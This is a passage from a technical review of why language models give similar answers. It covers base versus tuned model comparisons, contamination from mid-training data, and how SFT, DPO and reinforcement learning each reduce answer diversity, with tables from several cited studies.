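To correct for different amounts of practice, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before measuring MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems before measuring GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, mostly because the older models improved much more.

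The researchers also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of older models on the same data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The difference disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned both groups.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that memorised test questions are the main cause of the newer models' advantage. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers took each model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorisation should have helped in both formats.

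These results show that two models can both be called "base" after very different amounts of practice at answering questions, which complicates any comparison between them. Because the results concern questions with correct answers, they don't show that newer base models share chatbots' preferences, such as a favorite tree.

Researchers would need to change the correction before using it to study agreement. Training every model on the same solutions to mathematics problems is harmless because the solutions are correct, but training them all on the same replies to "Name a flower" could create the agreement that the researchers wanted to measure. They could instead draw the replies evenly from a long list, which would teach the format without favouring any flower. Because that might also teach the models to vary their answers, a fair comparison would then look at how each model ranks the possible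 answers.

### What a base-versus-tuned comparison leaves out

Let A_web be the agreement between two models trained only on human web text, A_base their agreement after mid-training, and A_tuned their agreement after post-training. Then

A_tuned − A_web = (A_base − A_web) + (A_tuned − A_base)

Comparing base models with their tuned versions measures only the effect of post-training. If assistant-style text in mid-training has already raised agreement between models, the comparison understates the effect of such text and attributes the increase to the base model, where it is easy to mistake for an effect of human writing.

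Flan and the Tülu 3 data make up only about 0.1% of OLMo 3's training text before post-training. They may still matter, because their influence depends on their share of the text that resembles a chatbot prompt. Suppose one web token in 10,000 belongs to a request followed by a direct answer. The 6 trillion tokens of pretraining would then contain 600 million such tokens, and the 6.1 billion from Flan and Tülu 3 would make up 91% of all such text. At one in 1,000, they would make up about half. Both rates are invented, but anyone could estimate the real one from OLMo's public corpus.

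This text also appears near the end of base training, which probably gives it more influence on the model. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added test material to the pretraining data of some models but not others. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell back as pretraining continued. Much less pretraining follows mid-training text, so its effect has less opportunity to fade.

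They also found that SFT and reinforcement learning brought the leaked information back, although neither used any test material. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between base and tuned models, because someone who tested the models only before and after post-training would have concluded that post-training taught them the answers. If preferences for jokes or trees behave the same way, a preference that seems to arrive with SFT could have entered the model much earlier.

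An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that instruction data in mid-training sometimes changes very little. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on C4, made Flan 5% of the mix for the last third or so of training, and compared these models with ones that had continued on C4 alone. After the same SFT, the two versions of the largest model predicted the reference answers in four datasets almost equally well, with losses that differed by at most 0.002. But a mix containing 20% code lowered the loss on a programming dataset from 2.17 to 1.89.

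However, average loss is an insensitive measure of preferences, since a model's favourite tree could change without visibly affecting the loss. The models were also small, and Flan contains much less chatbot writing than the reasoning data in OLMo 3. A better test would be to sample answers to open questions from the same pairs of models.

This limits what base models can show about why answers are similar. If two base models rank the same answer first, their own later post-training can't be the reason, but training on text from a shared teacher model such as QwQ could be. Even then, the preference might come from human writing, because the teacher also learned from the web.

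### Cleaner controls

One way around the problem is to use a base model too old to have been trained on much chatbot text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) chose OpenAI's davinci-002 for this reason in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout. They point out that nobody can rule out training on other models' output for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral. They call davinci-002 only "relatively" clean, and OpenAI has not published the data that would confirm it.

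In their experiment, models read the first 500 words of a British text and continued it. The researchers compared each continuation with the author's own on six dimensions of style. Nearly all the models shifted towards explicit reference, spelling out what a text refers to instead of relying on the situation. The shift was small for davinci-002. Yet the base version of Llama 3.1, a newer and possibly contaminated model, matched the authors' style best overall.

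That result doesn't show that Llama is suitable for experiments on agreement. Five hundred words of human prose give a model strong cues about what kind of text to write, so it could continue a memoir like a person and still answer "Name a tree" like a chatbot.

Testing an old base model would be most informative if it shared the chatbots' favourite answers. If davinci-002 ranked "oak" and "carrot" first after a few example questions and answers, those preferences would be very unlikely to depend on chatbot text. Pythia would also be a good model to test, because its training corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020 and is searchable.

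A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an old model that fails to prefer "oak" may not have understood the prompt. All the Pythia models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested scored no better than chance on MMLU, but after the extra practice they improved with computation much as the newer Qwen 1.5 models did.

Researchers could avoid this difficulty by training one model on Common Crawl snapshots from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another, with the same recipe, on later snapshots. If the later model's answers were closer to chatbots' answers, model-written text would be a likely cause, though the web has also changed in other ways. Training a third model on the later snapshots, without the pages that a detector flags as model-written, would help separate the two explanations.

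### Phi-4, the most divergent model

Phi-4's answers were the least typical in Parikh's census, so synthetic text does not always make models more alike. Phi-4's score of 5.30 bits means that only about one in 40 of the other models' answers matched a typical answer from Phi-4. GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call Phi-4's teacher, scored 1.63 bits, or about one in three. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% never appeared among the other models' answers.

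Part of the gap comes from sampling, since Phi-4 gave about five different answers in every eight tries. With greedy decoding, its score fell to 3.32 bits, or about one match in ten. That was still the highest score of any model, so Phi-4's first choices are unusual too. Excluding the most common answer, only 18% of Phi-4's distinct answers were the second or third most popular overall, compared with 82% for Claude Opus 4.5.

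Some of the answers are mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. But Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave and found that 15 were valid, including "pectolite" and "chrysanthemum". Small size isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and two smaller models, IBM's Granite 4.2 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, scored 1.72 and 1.45 bits.

Phi-4 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that more synthetic text always means more typical answers. It also fits poorly with the post-training account. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4 on about 8 billion tokens and then ran two rounds of DPO. For the second round, it collected about 850,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, and used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair was better. Phi-4 still did not give the usual favourite answers, despite training on GPT-4o's answers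 and judgments. Parikh describes the most divergent models as lightly tuned or tuned for particular personas, but two rounds of DPO are hardly light tuning.

One possible reason is that a teacher model passes on only the preferences that its text reveals. Microsoft made 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each from its own set of web pages, books, code or questions. A teacher asked to turn a passage about minerals into an exercise will write about the minerals in the passage, regardless of which ones it would name unprompted. GPT-4o judged accuracy, style and detail, none of which favours "oak" over "chestnut". Thousands of direct replies to short, open requests might have had a very different effect.

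Phi-4's results also fit the pretraining account quite well. Its corpus differs from ordinary web text more than most corpora do, so that account predicts unusual answers even after post-training with a common teacher. The amplification account also predicts unusual answers, but it predicts that Phi-4 would repeat them, and Phi-4 mostly doesn't.

None of this is strong evidence, because Phi-4 is a single model that differs from the others in many ways. Parikh tested the finished chatbot, not its base model, so his results can't show whether the synthetic pretraining text or post-training made the answers unusual.

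DeepSeek's models show how much can depend on other parts of training. DeepSeek trained v3-0324 partly on reasoning from R1, another of its models, and v3-0324 scored a fairly typical 1.61 bits. DeepSeek also used synthetic reasoning in developing the later v3.2, but that model scored 3.23 bits, the third highest in the census.

A controlled test would mid-train three copies of one base model. The first would train on synthetic exercises in the style of Phi-4, the second on an equal amount of a chatbot's replies to short open requests, and the third on human web text. If only the copy trained on the chatbot's replies became more likely to answer "oak", the kind of synthetic text would matter more than the amount.

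## Base models compared with their tuned versions

A base model and its tuned version have the same pretraining and mid-training. If one gives more varied answers than the other, the cause must be post-training or a difference in how researchers prompted the two. Several groups have compared the two, and most find that the tuned model's answers vary less. But nearly all of these groups measure how often one model repeats itself rather than how often different models agree.

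### Random numbers and games

Random numbers make a convenient test because researchers know how varied the answers should be. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until each had given 1,500 valid answers. They compared the base model with Meta's tuned version and with three versions tuned with the Allen Institute's Tülu recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. They tested models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

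All the tuned versions favoured 7, and Meta's gave that answer most of the time. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly. The tuned versions scored roughly ten times as high or more on χ², a standard measure of distance from an even spread.

But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, and people who try to pick a random number favour it too. West and Potts suggest that the preference may start in the base model and grow during tuning, which fits the amplification account. Meta and the Allen Institute tuned the same base model with different recipes, and 7 remained the most common answer in both tuned versions.

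The results differ for a wider range of numbers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. The favourites of tuned models from five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Only one of the 15 possible pairs among these six models shares a favourite, so most pairs would rarely agree, even though each model repeats itself.

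Jang and colleagues then compared base and tuned models from three families. They told each model the probabilities to follow, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and asked for 200 draws, one at a time. The error in the table is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, averaged over five targets.

| Model | Error of base model | Error of tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
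| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good at this either. Each missed the two uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. On the 70/30 target, tuned Llama had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats its most likely choice. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. In a hiding game, the base model escaped 76% of the time and the tuned versions between 31% and 53%, compared with about 86% for a player hiding at random. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, though the tuned models seemed to write more pleasant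 ones.

In one exception, three of the four large tuned models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did when asked for ten random numbers in a single reply. This was partly because they repeated fewer numbers. Their lists most often contained no repeats, while truly random lists of this length most often contain three, as the base model's did. A model can therefore produce a varied list even if it keeps giving the same answer in separate conversations.

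### Topics, facts and colours

Tuned models also cover fewer topics. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) wanted varied text for training other models. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B write 500 messages for internet discussion groups, choosing one of 20 groups for each message. The base model used 19 groups and the tuned model used 14, although a caption in the paper gives the tuned model's coverage as 60%, which would be 12. The base model's messages were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the tuned model's.

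Zhu and colleagues ran the tuned model at a temperature of 1.0 and the base model at 0.7. The higher temperature should have made the tuned model's answers more varied, so the difference between the models would probably be larger at equal temperatures.

The size of the loss varies widely between models. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. It grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring words, then counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

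| Model | Questions with only one group of answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.0% |

By this measure, tuned Mistral repeated itself no more often than base Qwen. The models differ in size as well as training, so the table can't show why Qwen lost so much more variety. The percentages also depend on how Liu grouped the answers. In a run on all 790 questions, one tuned model's rate was 40% when he compared word pairs and 79% when he compared embeddings.

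*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether a model can imitate a population of people who think differently. The study is relevant to this debate but provides less evidence about base models than its title might suggest. It simulated 150 people with each model by describing a different person in each prompt, changing the temperature, or adding unrelated text. Each simulated person chose a colour twice for each of 199 words. If the simulated people really differ, one person's two choices for a word should be closer than choices by two different people.

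People scored 15.82 on one measure of diversity, and every model scored far lower. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 points lower than their "non-aligned" counterparts. Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern when models judged which animals or politicians were most alike.

However, four of the five "non-aligned" models had already had instruction tuning, and one had also had reinforcement learning. The only true base model was Llama 2, and the researchers dropped it from both sets of results because it gave too many invalid answers. The study therefore compares two kinds of tuned model. In some pairs, different developers had tuned the same base model, so the two models may also differ in their instruction data.

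### How much of the variety is error?

Mistakes and off-topic answers make a model's output look varied. This is especially a problem with TruthfulQA, because its questions have correct answers. A model that can answer a question correctly should do so all ten times, so some of tuned Qwen's repetition may be an improvement. Base Qwen's low repetition rate could come from wrong and off-topic answers as well as from a wider range of good ones.

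Zhu and colleagues measured quality by mixing one model-written example with three real ones and asking GPT-4o to pick the worst. In almost every task, the base model's examples were easier to pick out than the tuned model's. But this test also favours typical examples over unusual ones. Real data contains some unusual examples, so a model that always wrote the most typical email could look better than the real emails.

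A more useful test is whether the varied text helps train another model. Zhu and colleagues had both versions of Llama write 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions, then fine-tuned a small model on each set. The small model solved about 22% of a sample of real problems after training on the base model's set and 18% after training on the tuned model's. It solved 30% when the tuned model corrected the base model's problems before training.

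The base model's problems were not worse training material than the tuned model's, which suggests that the base model's variety isn't all error. At least some of the variety seems to be in the ideas for the problems, which remain after another model corrects the arithmetic. The result doesn't show how much of the variety is useful, and it may not apply to jokes or metaphors, which have no arithmetic to correct.

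The same kind of test would help with one-word answers, such as when models are asked to name a tree. Researchers could remove every answer that isn't a tree, then compare how varied the base and tuned models' remaining answers are. They should also report how many answers they removed, because a base model that usually fails may name only the most familiar trees when it succeeds.

### Could the prompts explain the difference?

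A base model only continues text, so researchers often have to show it example answers, which can affect how much its own answers vary. Zhu and colleagues gave three examples to both the base model and its tuned version. On one programming task, the base model copied phrases from the examples, and its answers became more alike than the tuned model's (average cosine similarity of 0.47 versus 0.39).

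Jang and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

new weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the tuned one. Values above 1 extend the change that tuning made. For Qwen2.5, the error on the random-draw task rose from 0.20 at α = 0 to 0.46 at α = 1 and 0.52 at α = 1.25. The probability of the model's top answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95.

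Further training doesn't always have the same effect. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, which Jang and colleagues describe as non-instruction text. Qwen2.5-Coder's error was 0.17, slightly lower than the original base model's. Together, these results are good evidence that post-training itself reduces variety within a model, at least on this task, and that the prompt isn't the only cause.

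### Do tuned models agree more with one another?

A model can keep giving the same answer without agreeing with other models, as the favourite numbers from 1 to 100 show. Researchers therefore also need to compare how often base models from different developers agree with how often tuned ones do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made such a comparison using multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for accuracy. Their measure is

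κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. For questions with n options, expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. This is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means they agree only that often, and 1 means they always agree.

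Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was steeper among pairs of tuned models than among pairs of base models. They suggest that developers may have used similar instruction datasets, but they did not test this.

There are also figures for a few pairs. Falcon3 comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon3 Mamba does not use the transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

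| Pair of models | κ, base versions | κ, tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 7B and Falcon3 Mamba 7B | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Every pair of models agreed more after tuning. Before tuning, Falcon3 7B was most similar to the other Falcon model. Afterwards, it was more similar to Llama and Mistral, as one would expect if different developers had taught their models the same things in post-training.

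But sharpening alone can also raise κ. Suppose two identical models answer questions with four options. On half the questions, both give the correct option a probability of 40% and the others 20% each. On the other half, both give 40% to the same wrong option and 20% to each of the others. Their observed agreement is 0.28 and their expected agreement is about 0.25, so κ is only 0.04, even though the models are identical. If tuning moves all the probability to the option that was already most likely, observed agreement and κ both rise to 1, although the most likely option hasn't changed on any question.

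The low scores for base models could therefore mean that the models have different top options, or that they have the same top options but give them less probability. Both the post-training account and the amplification account can explain the increase. Goel and colleagues also calculated a version of κ that uses only each model's top option, and across all the models it rose with accuracy much as the original κ did. Comparing that version between base pairs and tuned pairs would show whether tuning makes models share a top option more often. Even then, the result might not hold for open questions, because multiple-choice questions offer a fixed list of options.

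Parikh's one-word prompts are closer to open questions. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 15% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer among his 105 chatbots, compared with 40% of the tuned version's. But he gave the base models only the bare prompt to continue, so some of the increase must come from learning to answer at all.

To separate the two effects, Parikh also compared the probabilities that models gave to about six popular answers, prompting the base models in a question-and-answer format. In samples from OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT raised the share of the common answer from 23% to 54%, an increase of 31 percentage points. When he looked only at the probabilities of the popular answers, its share rose from 44% to 58%, an increase of 14 points. The levels aren't directly comparable because the second method ignores all other answers, but the base model already favoured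 the common answer far more than its raw samples suggested.

### Two models from one DeepSeek base

Post-training can also make a model less like the others. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a pretrained base, but v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in Parikh's census and v3.2 scored 3.23. About one in three of the other models' answers therefore matched a typical answer from v3-0324, compared with about one in nine for v3.2.

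The older model gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in seven. Answers from v3.2 included Esperanto and Swahili for a language and the Charleston for a dance. The difference probably doesn't come from the companies that hosted the models. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh ran some categories with both models on the same host and found the same contrast.

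With greedy decoding, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03 bits, which reduced the gap from 1.62 bits to 0.55. About two thirds of the original gap therefore came from v3.2 sampling more widely, and the rest came from less typical first choices. Later DeepSeek models moved back towards the others, with v4-flash scoring 1.89 bits and v4-pro 1.81 at a requested temperature of 1.

These results are hard to explain if pretraining alone determines how much models agree. They fit the amplification account if v3.2's later training sharpened its answers less, but that wouldn't explain the remaining gap between the first choices. The post-training account can also explain the results, since DeepSeek used a new reinforcement learning recipe for v3.2. However, the continued training before that stage may have contributed.

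The comparison is also between two tuned models. Without scores for their common base model, we can't tell whether v3.2's training removed some of the agreement that post-training usually adds or just added less of it.

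## How much variety each post-training stage removes

To tell which stage of post-training narrowed a model's answers, researchers need checkpoints saved between stages, not just the base and finished models. Few developers publish these intermediate checkpoints, but four studies have used them. Three find that much of the narrowing is in place after SFT, while Liu's *The Alignment Tax* attributes it to DPO.

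### How SFT narrows answers

An SFT dataset typically pairs each request with one reference answer, often written by a tuned model called the teacher. Let t(y | x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to request x, and let q(y | x) be the probability that the student, the model in training, gives it. Over many examples, the student's average loss is

−Σ t(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ q)

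Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a teacher's answers instead of web text. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the teacher does. SFT therefore makes a model's answers less varied if the teacher's answers vary less than the base model's, as they usually will if the teacher is a tuned model.

Suppose a base model says "oak" 30% of the time when asked for a tree, while the teacher says "oak" 80% of the time and "maple" 20%. With enough examples, the student will move to the teacher's percentages. A real dataset contains few requests for trees, so the student mostly has to generalise from how the teacher answers other requests. If training repeats the same few examples many times, the student may also memorise those answers and vary even less than the teacher.

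If two developers use this teacher and both students copy it perfectly, an answer from one student matches an answer from the other with probability Σ t(y | x)². This is also the probability that two of the teacher's own answers match, here 0.68. The students would agree that often even if their base models had nothing in common.

Using more teachers helps only if the teachers disagree. If a dataset draws equally on k teachers, each with repetition W, and any two teachers match with probability B, then a student that copies the mixture has repetition

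W/k + (1 − 1/k)·B

With W = 0.68 and two teachers that never agree, the student's repetition falls to 0.34. If the teachers match with probability 0.6, it falls only to 0.64, and even with ten such teachers it would still be about 0.61. Chatbots already agree on many prompts, so a developer who adds more of them as teachers may gain little variety on those prompts.

Different developers sometimes train on text from the same model. DeepSeek's R1 supplied training text for both v3-0324 and the Think version of OLMo 3. Most companies don't say which models wrote their SFT data, so outsiders don't know how common this is.

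### Three lines of training from one base

Karouzos and colleagues studied OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters, for which the Allen Institute published checkpoints from three lines of post-training:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through SFT on text from R1 and QwQ-32B, then DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data contain about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
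- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. The institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with separate versions for areas such as mathematics and code.

The researchers took prompts from 15 sets of tasks, including stories, summaries, contested questions, mathematics and code. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written reasoning, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 sets.

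| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both end with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. The estimated number of distinct answers among the 16 samples falls from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models. Nearly all of Think's loss happens at SFT, while Instruct also loses a good deal at DPO.

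Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think learns from two teachers with related training that write similar answers, so its range is already narrow after SFT and DPO removes little more. Instruct's SFT data comes from more varied sources, so its range is wider until DPO narrows it.

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The model's diversity therefore fell from 100% to 38% after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, and fell to 39% and then 34% in the last two stages. The second round of SFT restored some variety, as the formula predicts when the new data are more varied than the model's current answers.

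The 38% figure for Instruct therefore does not measure how much variety its SFT data would remove from a fresh base model. Nobody has run that experiment, and the result could be higher or lower. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, since Instruct's leaves out written reasoning and adds examples of using software tools. Researchers could test the two-teacher explanation by fine-tuning copies of one base model on answers to the same requests, varying only how many teachers wrote the answers.

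Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data affect when a model reaches its lowest diversity but not how low it goes. The similar end points are also weaker evidence for this than they seem. Instruct had already been through Think's SFT, and the two lines share a pool of DPO prompts and a reinforcement learning method. Any of these could explain why they end with similar diversity.

RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety, but the training also improved the model less. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% at the first attempt, the RL-Zero versions 50% to 61%, and Think 93%. A language model judging stories preferred RL-Zero's to the base model's about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's in more than 97% of comparisons.

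Reinforcement learning can also narrow answers sharply on particular tasks. On GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct.

### Which part of the loss is real narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues used six sets of tasks whose answers a program can check, so that they could separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. They measured diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls by 0.10 among all answers and by 0.06 among correct ones, 60% of the loss is real narrowing.

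| Tasks | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | Under 10% |
| MBPP, programming | 38% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| IFEval, writing under format rules | 83% |

The researchers couldn't make this split for open questions, such as requests for jokes or metaphors, because these have no correct answers. IFEval is probably the closest to such questions, because its rules restrict the form of a text but leave much of its content free. If it is a good guide, most of the loss of variety on open questions is genuine narrowing.

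Variety also fell more in meaning than in wording. In stories, diversity of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This matters for Liu's results, because a measure that compares only wording could miss most of the narrowing.

Think might also give similar answers because it reasons before answering. The researchers tested this by making it skip the reasoning, and they report that diversity did not recover. Their detailed results show this for most tasks, but on all three sets of summaries the finished model's diversity roughly doubled. On one set it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added variety may come from errors. On stories and contested questions, diversity rose only a little, which supports the researchers' view that training had narrowed the answers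 themselves.

### Distance from other developers' models

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model repeats itself. Parikh instead scored checkpoints against the 105 chatbots in his study, to measure how close a model's answers are to those of other developers' models. The scores are average surprisals in bits, so a lower score means more typical answers.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
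|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

For OLMo 3.1 32B, about one in 59 of the chatbots' answers matched a typical answer from the base model. After SFT, about one in five matched a typical answer from the fine-tuned model. SFT accounts for 92% of this model's total shift towards the chatbots' answers and 81% of the smaller OLMo's. Tülu's answers also became more similar to the chatbots' during SFT, then slightly less similar during DPO and reinforcement learning.

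The drop in score at SFT overstates how much variety that stage removes, because part of the drop comes from the model learning to answer at all. Under Parikh's formula, an answer that no chatbot gave scores nearly 10 bits. Tülu's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 8.69 bits, so many of its continuations probably didn't answer the question.

The later steps don't have this weakness, since every checkpoint from SFT onwards can follow the instruction. DPO brought the two OLMo models' answers 0.26 and 0.38 bits closer to the chatbots'. SFT brought them much closer than that, even if half of its effect was only the models learning to answer.

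Scores can be compared within a row but not with the scores of the 105 chatbots, because Parikh ran these checkpoints on his own machines. The final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits there but 1.90 bits through a commercial host.

### Similarity from SFT onwards

Fortier and colleagues measured repetition in longer answers. They gave OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints the 100 open questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers to each, and calculated the average cosine similarity between answers from the same checkpoint.

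| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The paper concludes that convergence is already established after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to it. DPO and RLVR mostly raised similarity without changing which prompts got the most similar answers. When prompts were ranked by answer similarity, the rank correlation between consecutive stages was at least 0.87 for every model.

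The experiment leaves out the base models because they would have needed different prompts. It can therefore show how similar the answers are after SFT, but not how much of that similarity SFT added.

The word "modestly" also fits OLMo better than Tülu. If we measure diversity as 1 minus similarity, DPO removed about 14% of the diversity the OLMo models had left after SFT, and about a third of what the Tülu models had left. The smaller Tülu model's similarity after SFT was 0.706, which is within the 0.70 to 0.72 range that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers with different ideas. By this measure alone, there is little sign that its answers shared ideas until after DPO.

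Some of Tülu's increase may come from style. When asked for three instrumental songs for a rainy night, the smaller model gave a bare list after SFT. After DPO, it introduced the list with a remark about the moody atmosphere and described each song. If every reply follows this pattern, their embeddings will be similar even when the songs differ. This is a single sample, so it only illustrates how style could raise the score.

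### Why Liu blames DPO

Liu sampled ten answers to each of the first 200 TruthfulQA questions from each of three checkpoints: the base model Mistral 7B, a version after SFT, and Zephyr, which adds DPO. He grouped two answers together if they shared at least 40% of their pairs of neighbouring characters, then counted the questions whose ten answers all fell into one group.

| Stage | Questions with only one group | Average number of groups |
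|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 |
| SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |

Liu writes in the abstract that this test "localizes the cause to DPO, not SFT". The first column favours DPO, but its percentages represent only three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. In the second column, the two stages removed almost the same amount, 0.65 and 0.62 groups. In the detailed results, Liu acknowledges that both stages reduced diversity and limits his claim about DPO to the questions where all ten answers fell into one group.

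Counting complete collapses, where all ten samples are the same answer, tends to make the last stage look responsible for the lost variety. If a model gives its most common answer with probability p, all ten samples are that answer with probability p¹⁰, which stays small until p is close to 1.

| Probability of the favourite answer | Chance that all ten samples match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
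| 0.9 | 35% |

If SFT raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 and DPO raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, each stage adds 0.2 to the favourite's probability. Measured by the count, DPO would still account for nearly all of the collapse.

Another of Liu's measures better supports his conclusion. The average entropy per token, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, fell from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after SFT and to 0.776 after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came from DPO. But entropy per token also reflects word choice, so it can fall even when the model's range of ideas doesn't narrow.

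The measured loss of diversity also depends on which questions are asked. Karouzos and colleagues break down, by type of prompt, how much of the base model's diversity Instruct retained.

| Prompts | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 45% | 33% |
| General instructions | 53% | 38% | 35% |
| Stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Contested topics | 35% | 24% | 22% |

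The stage that appears to remove the most variety from this model depends on the test, with DPO removing the most on TruthfulQA and SFT the most on stories. Liu compared the stages using only TruthfulQA.

Even on TruthfulQA, the result depends on the SFT data. Think kept only 34% of the base model's diversity after SFT, on the same questions and starting from the same base model. Zephyr's developers used different SFT data from the Allen Institute's, so Liu's result could reflect SFT data that left more variety for DPO to remove.

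Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3 8B, and the result gives no support for blaming DPO for the loss of variety. Two of the other studies also tested Tülu at this size, so their results show how much the choice of measure and prompts can affect the findings when the model is nearly the same.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups among ten TruthfulQA answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | Not tested | 9.31 |
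| Entropy of one-word answers, in bits | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| Cosine similarity of answers to open questions | Not tested | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |

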